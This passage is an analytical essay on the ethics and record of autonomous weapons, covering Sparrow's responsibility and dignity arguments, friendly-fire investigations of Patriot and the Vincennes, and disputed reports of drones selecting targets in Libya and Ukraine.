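In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) argues that whether someone is a combatant depends on context, and often on politics, so a better camera would not solve the problem of identifying combatants. In some places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A man holding a rifle over his head may be surrendering, or he may be keeping it dry while he wades across a river.

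Judging proportionality is even harder. Sparrow points out that the number of civilian deaths an attack may acceptably cause depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it, what would happen if the attack came later, and whether there would be another chance. The governor reduces most of this to one number, n, which someone enters before the mission. If a ceasefire is due in an hour, destroying the convoy may achieve almost nothing, and n should fall. Engineers could write a rule for ceasefires, but they would then need another for a convoy that has started to retreat and another for one that has picked up wounded civilians.

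A supporter of Arkin can answer that soldiers have no complete list of rules either, and that tired soldiers judge proportionality badly. This is a fair point. Settling the dispute would depend partly on comparing the error rates of soldiers and machines in the same conditions, and Arkin's figures cover only soldiers.

Sparrow also questions whether making fewer mistakes than people is enough to make a weapon acceptable. That standard judges the weapon by total consequences, which many moral theories reject. If the man at the trench has a right not to be shot, making other prisoners safer on average does not justify shooting him. Still, Sparrow thinks critics have underestimated the case for autonomous targeting in narrow settings, where telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is much easier. He doubts that using such weapons against infantry in cities will be ethical in the foreseeable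 future.

### Who answers for the death

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial if an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no error. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who deliberately bombed the soldiers would face a war crimes charge.

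Sparrow's first premise is that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. An army that does not meet this condition treats its enemies "like vermin", and the dead man's family can never learn who killed him or why. His second premise is that nobody can fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does:

- The programmers built a system that makes its own choices, and they could not predict this one.
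- The commander launched the weapon but did not control what it then decided.
- The machine made the decision, but nobody can punish a machine.

He concludes that this responsibility gap would make it unethical to use such weapons in war. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) covers the same question and adds the manufacturer to those who might be held responsible.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. It concerns machines that act for reasons of their own, and he says that "fire and forget" missiles raise no new ethical questions. A drone that misclassifies a surrender as an attack does not act for reasons of its own either, but its software may be unpredictable, and Sparrow thinks unpredictability is enough to raise difficult questions.

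The usual reply is that the commander is responsible. Schmitt (2013) opens an article on the subject with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. Schieman, too, grants that people are in an obvious sense responsible for the lethal robots they release. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a crowd cannot excuse herself by saying that she didn't choose whom it would bite. On this view, a weapon's unpredictability makes the commander more culpable, because she knew about it when she launched the weapon.

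Sparrow anticipated this reply. He objects that officers would sometimes be entirely responsible for actions "over which they had no control". *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes the passage. The dog's owner is to blame because releasing it was reckless. But a commander might study the drone's tests, know that it misreads one surrender in 10,000, and send it only where surrenders are unlikely. If it then kills the man at the trench, calling her a murderer seems unjust.

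Yet the commander did accept a known risk, as artillery officers do when they fire shells that sometimes land wide, and she can answer for that decision. If nobody had measured the error rate, she was reckless to launch. If the manufacturer had hidden it, the manufacturer is to blame. Someone bears some responsibility in each case, so the gap in responsibility is narrower than Sparrow claims. A gap remains because the dead man's family wants someone to answer for killing him, and the commander answers only for taking a risk.

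In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks, so they had "selected a target category, not a victim". He thinks courts would struggle to convict a commander in such circumstances, because international criminal law requires intent.

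It is also unfair to hold a commander responsible if she had no means of judging the risk. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical officer who has ninety seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended. She did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it, and her legal officer has thirty of those seconds to advise her. Australian law still holds her responsible. The article suggests that units require a second officer's approval for riskier strikes and keep a record of the model, its stated confidence and the checks people made. These records would at least show what she could have known.

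### Whether an accurate killing can still wrong the victim

Suppose the man was about to attack the next trench rather than surrender, and the drone correctly identifies him as a target and kills him without harming anyone else. Some people believe that this still wrongs him. They argue that killing an enemy is compatible with respecting him as a person only if someone recognises him as a person and decides that he must die. A machine that matches an image to a target profile does not recognise him as a person, so on this view the killing violates his dignity even when the match is accurate.

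Sparrow bases this argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even violence against an enemy must be a response to him as a person. A soldier may shoot an enemy in a trench because of what that enemy is doing to the soldier and his comrades. Sparrow argues that a robot's attack lacks this relation between two people.

Critics reply that many accepted weapons also kill people whom no one has considered individually. A gun crew shelling a grid square ten kilometres away doesn't know who is there. If this makes using the drone wrong, it seems to make using the artillery wrong too. A defender could say that the gun crew at least decided to kill whoever was in the square, but the commander who launched the drone made much the same decision.

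Sparrow accepts much of this. He says the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, then whether its use is disrespectful depends on convention, meaning what people take that way of killing to express. He believes such conventions matter enough to justify a ban. For instance, mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, but most people consider it an outrage, and armies forbid it.

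If the drone wrongly shot one surrendering soldier in 100 and human troops wrongly shot one in 20, the man at the trench might prefer to surrender to the drone. Sparrow considers an argument for autonomous weapons that appeals to consent, and replies that it also relies on counting consequences. He may be right that the man's preference doesn't make the killing respectful, but it would still be hard to argue that a ban was for the man's own sake.

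### Soldiers who refuse and soldiers who obey

Another argument against autonomous weapons is that they will carry out criminal orders that soldiers might refuse. Suppose an officer orders his unit to take no prisoners. A soldier who sees an enemy climb out to surrender, with his rifle over his head, might refuse to shoot or aim wide, but a drone with the same order will fire. If armies replace soldiers with machines, commanders who want to commit crimes will no longer need anyone's cooperation.

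The record of soldiers is discouraging. In the Surgeon General's survey that Arkin cites, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Just under 10% said that their unit changed its rules of engagement to get the mission done. These answers don't measure how many would refuse a direct order. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which every man in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or helped with the murder of noncombatants. That figure combines witnesses with participants, so it doesn't show how many obeyed orders.

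At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Some men refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety. Refusal saved some people, but the massacre went ahead because far too few men refused.

Even rare refusal can matter when a crime needs many participants. If an order needs twenty soldiers and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one operator with the same chance of refusing can launch twenty drones, the chance of a refusal is only 5%. This calculation overstates the protection soldiers provide, because it treats their choices as independent when they copy one another, and a single refusal may not stop the rest. But the number of people involved clearly matters. Sharkey noted in 2009 that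 the US Army wanted robots that would let one soldier start a large-scale attack.

Soldiers also resist without saying so. Arkin cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only 15% of the men interviewed after Second World War battles had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned Marshall's methods. Arkin treats the figure as evidence of how hard it is to make people fight, but soldiers' reluctance to shoot also protects the people they are facing.

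Arkin's side can answer the argument from refusal by pointing out that the ethical governor also blocks actions whenever a prohibition applies. Arkin adds that robots working alongside soldiers could report the crimes they observe. A governor might well stop a vengeful lieutenant from bombing a hospital, but it offers less protection against the lieutenant's superiors, because the army controls the list of prohibitions. In the prototype, each prohibition can be made active or inactive, and changing the stored laws of war takes the permission of two people, so the software cannot prevent a crime that both of them want committed.

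The balance therefore depends on whether atrocities start with troops or with their leaders. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, recklessness, the wish to force a population to comply, and genocide, and observes that such thinking is alien to machines. This is an advantage against revenge and recklessness, which often begin with the troops. But genocide and forced compliance are usually policies, and leaders who adopt them need only a weapon that follows orders. Machines could plausibly reduce the killing that troops start and make the killing that leaders order easier.

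A human approval step means someone can still refuse. The article on The Cove ends with a reminder to officers: "You can say no." But an officer who never says no adds nothing, like the supervisor in the off-switch game who approves every strike.

### What people in nine countries think

If respect for an enemy depends partly on convention, as Sparrow suggests, then it matters what people think of killing by machine. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, May 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between late January and early March 2026, using quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

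Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not directly involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also said how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

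| Average score, 1–7 | Finding supply routes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

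The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People in Spain agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions, yet on average rated a machine that does so as fairly appropriate. The question's wording may partly explain this, since it described a defensive system attacking enemy units on a battlefield. People were also less sure about the weapon than about the principle. In Germany, 934 of the 1,000 respondents gave an opinion on the principle, but only 754 rated the weapon.

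General optimism about AI was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, and each extra point of willingness to use military force with 0.17 more. Moral opposition to autonomous killing had almost no relation to support for military AI overall, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology that its enemies will use. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot establish what causes these opinions, and it left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

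The results give governments some idea of what voters will tolerate, and they count against any claim that the public rejects military AI as a whole. They don't show whether a drone can recognise a surrender or whether its commander deserves punishment, and a majority can be wrong about what is moral. They are more relevant to Sparrow's argument from convention, because respondents also tended to agree that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, with average agreement of 5.15 out of 7 in the United States and 5.65 in Germany. But none of the questions were about respect for the victim, and Sparrow's argument depends on whether people would consider it a greater insult for their son to be killed by a machine than by an enemy soldier.

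## Accident investigations of automated air defences

Automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner. Military investigators have examined some of these accidents using recordings, wreckage and crew testimony. The fullest public reports concern the US Army's Patriot missile in Iraq in 2003 and the US Navy cruiser Vincennes in 1988. In the Patriot case, the crew believed software that had misidentified an aircraft. The Vincennes crew reached a wrong conclusion even though the ship's computer held the correct data.

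### The Tornado over Kuwait

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van from which a small crew runs the engagement. Its software classifies each object on the radar by type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) classes Patriot as a human-supervised autonomous weapon, with an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle. In 2003 Patriot crews were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

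Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment should answer automatically. No answer came, so they fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

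The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. The software recognised hostile missiles partly by how they flew and partly by their failure to answer a challenge. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The misperception came from a poor description of the target, which the classification software applied exactly as written.

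The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. Ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to any challenge during the mission. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq.

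The board listed "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that its software fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace picture. The board thought that with a better picture they would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

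The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, according to the board. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives a figure of less than ten seconds. The board's figure is better supported because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The crew might have been able to radio the next battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The board also believed that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

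The Patriot crew fired the missile themselves and had the authority to hold fire, but they had no information independent of the system they were supposed to be checking. Their supervision was nominal in that sense, and their training weakened it further because the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. That finding clears the crew, but it also means that the procedures allowed them to fire.

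### The F/A-18 and the shortage of real targets

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Hawley says the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance in the war, but its full report is secret. The published summary describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic" but does not specify which mode the battery that shot White down was in, or whether anyone there had a real chance to refuse the engagement. The loss resulted from a misperception, but it remains unclear whether supervision was absent or nominal.

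The Board observed that Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which automatic operation makes sense. In 30 days of war, however, it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

American Patriot batteries in Iraq wrongly shot at friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in every 20,500. That rate is low, but the batteries had only nine real missiles to engage, so two of their eleven targets were friendly aircraft. If they had engaged 400 missiles and shot down the same two jets, about one engagement in 200 would have been wrong, though the software would have been no better at recognising a Tornado. At the ratio of sorties to missiles seen in Iraq, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 455,000 sorties to limit wrongful shots to one for every hundred real missiles.

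The Board also found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was properly fixed. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships shared what they detected less well than people assumed, and a battery could be "very much alone".

### What the Army knew before the war

Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, worried about his operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked Hawley's team to look further back. The team found that earlier operational tests had shown the software misclassifying what it tracked. Engineers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no test checked whether they could.

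Patriot's evolution made this assumption easy to miss. When the Army first fielded it in the early 1980s, operators did much of the work by hand. Engineers automated more of that work with each upgrade, until the crew's main job was to supervise a machine. Yet the Army kept training crews in set routines and tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

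Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, which is easier to isolate in an experiment than in an accident investigation. He avoids putting too much blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. That seems right, because an officer told for years to trust the system is unlikely to start questioning it in the minute when doing so would help.

### Vincennes and the climbing airliner

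Aegis is a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and displays them to a warship's crew. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes.

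The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the airliner. One crew member selected it on his console to check its IFF signal. His receiver picked up signals only from one range of distances, which he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft, and he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. During that time it picked up a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by the weather. He announced an F-14, and most of the people in the room accepted this.

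The second mistake was about height. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it had been climbing ever since take-off.

| | What crew members reported or later recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Military code linked to F-14s | Civilian code throughout |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
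| Altitude around the time of firing | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed around the time of firing | 445 knots | 380 knots |

The investigators never fully explained the false reports of a descent. The petty officer may have confused range with altitude, or others may have heard his falling ranges as falling altitudes. Navy doctors suggested that once he was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he unconsciously rejected information that did not fit. Faulty memory caused other errors. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell.

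The captain's principal air-warfare adviser could have caught the mistake by glancing at the read-out in front of him. Instead, he passed the report on, and later explained that he had "no reason to doubt" the men who gave it. Another officer had called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warning had no further effect.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

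The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. But he was not in a gunfight, and the airliner was going to pass his ship instead of heading straight for it. He might not have reached the same judgement aboard the Vincennes, where the captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During that time one of the Vincennes's guns jammed and the ship heeled over in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots.

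Aegis had the right data on the points that mattered most, but its designers had made some of those data hard to see in a hurry, so the crew were not solely at fault. The captain's large screens could not show altitude, and he relied on crew members to read it from smaller displays. One screen showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line, slightly out of place. The captain treated the aircraft's distance from the centre line as a sign that it was hostile, although it was well inside the corridor.

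The shootdown therefore resulted from misperception by the people supervising the system. CNAS argues that better automation for combining and processing the data might have prevented it. That is plausible for a clearer display, such as a large label reading "climbing", but less plausible for software that makes the decision itself, since Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft at all. Patriot classified its targets, but it misclassified two jets as missiles.

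The US military was investigating itself without access to the flight recorder. The findings on altitude and IFF are still strong because the ship's tapes match testimony from the Sides. Tapes cannot confirm Fogarty's opinion that Iran shared responsibility for the deaths by letting an airliner fly near a battle.

### The South African gun

In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a training exercise at Lohatlha. People often cite the accident as a case of a robot weapon firing on its own side. Early press reports suggested a possible software fault, but South African officials later blamed a mechanical failure. The publicly available evidence establishes the cause much less firmly than it does for the Tornado and Vincennes shootdowns.

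The Oerlikon accident was a malfunction on either account, but it is evidence about automation only if the computer control was at fault, because a broken part can also swing a hand-operated gun the wrong way. Soldiers were close by, but people standing near an automatic cannon can do very little once it starts firing in the wrong direction. The accident had victims, but it is poor evidence for any claim about machines choosing targets.

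### Remedies

After the Tornado shootdown, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning that would work for any type of IFF failure. Neither measure requires Patriot crews to be more sceptical of their system's identifications. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

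Fogarty recommended that Aegis have an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF receiver that would automatically follow the selected aircraft. He also recommended that crews train with airliners among the targets and that radio warnings make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Nobody faced disciplinary action. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

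For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and letting operators control more of what a battery does. Giving operators more control has proved difficult. The Army rewrote the software and created a new coordination centre at battalion level, so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. It tested the changes in 2006. Hawley, whose team observed the test, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. The request to release the new software still left these problems mostly unaddressed.

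Hawley also describes improvements then under way, including training that made crews think through unfamiliar situations. His account stops in 2007, so Patriot crews today may be better. But the test suggests that more human control is not enough by itself. Crews made many of the old mistakes because the Army had given them a larger role without preparing them for it.

### What accident reports leave out

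None of these investigations provides an accident rate that a commander could apply to the next war. Hawley puts Patriot's rate at 18%, based on two accidents in eleven engagements, but the same two accidents amount to about 0.005% of sorties. The rate would be smaller still if measured against Patriot batteries' observations of friendly aircraft, which the Defense Science Board notes may have numbered in the millions. Even if the eleven engagements had been independent trials, two failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

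There is no matching figure for people working without automation either. During the same war, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircrew mistook for an enemy missile site. Neither this incident nor the Tornado case shows how often pilots or software make mistakes. Arkin's argument needs a comparison between soldiers and machines in the same conditions, which these records cannot provide.

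Investigators also examine only the cases that went wrong. If operators stopped 98 of 100 wrongful launches, boards of inquiry would examine the other two and find poor supervision in both. The Register quotes someone describing how a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" If he prevented a launch, accident totals don't include it. The captain of the Vincennes held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had said he would engage. We know this only because he fired about two minutes later and the shootdown was investigated. A fair account would also include the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. None of them did any damage, but some might have got through if operators had been slower to trust the system.

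The chains of small failures in these reports fit Perrow's idea of a normal accident, but an investigator who works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find such a chain. The same IFF failure and missing codes may have been present on many nights without an accident. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

The record is weakest on systems that learn. The RAF board could identify the rule that led Patriot to classify a Tornado as a missile because programmers had written it down. Had Patriot learned to recognise missiles from thousands of radar tracks, there might have been no such rule, and the board would have had to rerun the software on similar tracks to see what caused the error. If Patriot had also kept learning after the shootdown, investigators would have needed a saved copy of the version that fired.

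## Battlefield reports of drones that chose their own targets

People who study attack drones in Libya and Ukraine usually have some wreckage and one side's account of what happened, whereas investigators of the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns had flight data, computer tapes and surviving crews. The drone reports still matter because they describe drones that flew at people and vehicles when nobody may have been able to call them back.

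### Why jamming moves decisions on board

Most small attack drones carry a camera and a radio. A pilot watches the video, picks a target and steers the drone into it. A jammer broadcasts noise on the radio's frequencies, so the pilot's screen goes blank and the drone stops receiving commands. Jamming is strongest close to the jammer, so a drone often loses contact with its pilot just before it reaches the equipment the jammer protects.

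Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second towards a truck whose jammer works out to 600 metres. Nobody can steer the drone for its last 24 seconds, but software can keep it pointed at an object the pilot has marked. The software has to lock on before the drone comes within 600 metres and the pilot loses the link, so a range of 300 metres is too short. With a range of one kilometre, the pilot can mark the truck in time, and the drone flies the last 40 seconds alone. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat.

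In that example, a person still chose the truck. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes this kind of software as a response to jamming and says Russia first used it on its Lancet-3 drone in 2023. The institute judged that such drones could not yet tell targets apart by themselves.

If stronger jamming covers the last ten kilometres of a drone's flight, the pilot loses the link before a truck comes into view. Either someone picks the target before launch, from a photograph or a map reference, or the software picks one when the drone arrives. A truck chosen before launch may have moved by then, so an army that wants to hit moving vehicles behind the jammers has a reason to leave the choice to software.

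Jamming is one reason to make drones autonomous. Another is that drone pilots have become prime targets, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report (Kramer, 2026). Armies can also avoid jamming without autonomy by sending the pilot's commands down a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, but the cable limits the drone's range and each drone still needs a pilot.

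CSIS says that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which gives armies a strong incentive to let software steer. The figure doesn't show that they gain anything more by letting software choose the target.

Reports of drones that did choose their own targets vary a great deal in quality:

| Report | Who makes the claim | What outsiders have checked |
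|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | A UN panel, in ambiguous wording | No particular strike |
| Ten quadcopters, Ukraine, 2024 | One drone maker | Nothing made public |
| V2U, Ukraine, from 2025 | Ukrainian analysts with recovered drones | CSIS compared the findings with interviews and open sources |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officials and forensic experts | Nvidia identified its computer in photographs of two other drones |

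### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Turkey had supplied the government with weapons including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

A UN panel of experts described the retreat in a report published in March 2021. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces the passage. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Several news outlets then suggested that robots might have hunted people on their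 own for the first time.

The passage does not establish that, because the word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and a drone that doesn't require a link to its operator may still have had one. A press account in Rešlová's collection applies the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's troops, but in the panel's text the phrase directly follows a mention of his Pantsir air-defence systems and appears to refer to them.

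Experts in the same collection disagree about the rest. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but that nobody outside knew whether it had. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a drone.

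The manufacturer's statements don't settle whether the drone attacked autonomously. STM had advertised on-board machine learning that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", but after the UN report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM had an interest in both statements, since advertising the feature could help sales and the denial could protect its reputation. Video of the attack might not settle the question either, because Kallenborn notes that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a pilot or its software is flying it.

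Even a confirmed strike would not have been the first by an autonomous weapon in the broad sense. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects. Drones that recognise targets by camera can make mistakes that the Harpy cannot. Kallenborn argues that image-recognition software might mistake a child walking down a street for a soldier, but the child would not be carrying a powerful radar.

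The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the important question is whether the drone could operate within the law, and that the debate over a first robot killing misses it. Retreating troops include wounded men and men trying to surrender. Software might detect that a soldier has thrown away his rifle, but a wounded man who cannot let go of his weapon still looks armed. Nasu says that a commander who knowingly used a drone that could not spare such people might in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which is a crime.

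### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises a June 2026 New Scientist interview in which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar that he dated to 2024. Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front with no link to an operator and no video feed. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

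The deaths are therefore an inference. Both armies were fighting for Chasiv Yar, and a pilot who found a body there hours later could not easily tell which weapon had killed the man. If each successful drone hit one target, about three of the ten succeeded. The other seven may have crashed or hit something that the piloted drones did not find.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone and says Kyiv has not officially confirmed it. As a drone maker, he has an obvious reason to describe drones as deadly. But his story also embarrasses his government, which officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack, so he is somewhat less likely to have made it up.

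Other publications have made the claim sound firmer than it is. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat but cites no new witness or document. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions the killings in the same sentence as an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, without making clear whether he confirmed them.

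Fedorov did acknowledge that Ukraine had more recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. His statement is better evidence that Ukraine has such software, because he was the minister responsible for it. It is not evidence of autonomous killing, since nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times's reporting.

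If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the quadcopters did what the people who launched them wanted, since those people had chosen an area and decided that anything in it could be attacked. A medic or a surrendering soldier would have been as much a target as the truck. The test would then be a case of people deliberately giving up supervision, and the important moral decision was where and when to launch. Tom's Hardware calls the test a one-off. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took that as a sign that keeping people in the loop was more effective, though an army might also abandon such a test for legal or political reasons.

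### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that has been in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian analysts have examined several that came down. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes from their work that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in battle. The analysts found no equipment for an operator to control the drone, but they found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. Observers had also seen V2Us fly through jamming, pick targets and coordinate in groups, apparently by recognising markings on one another.

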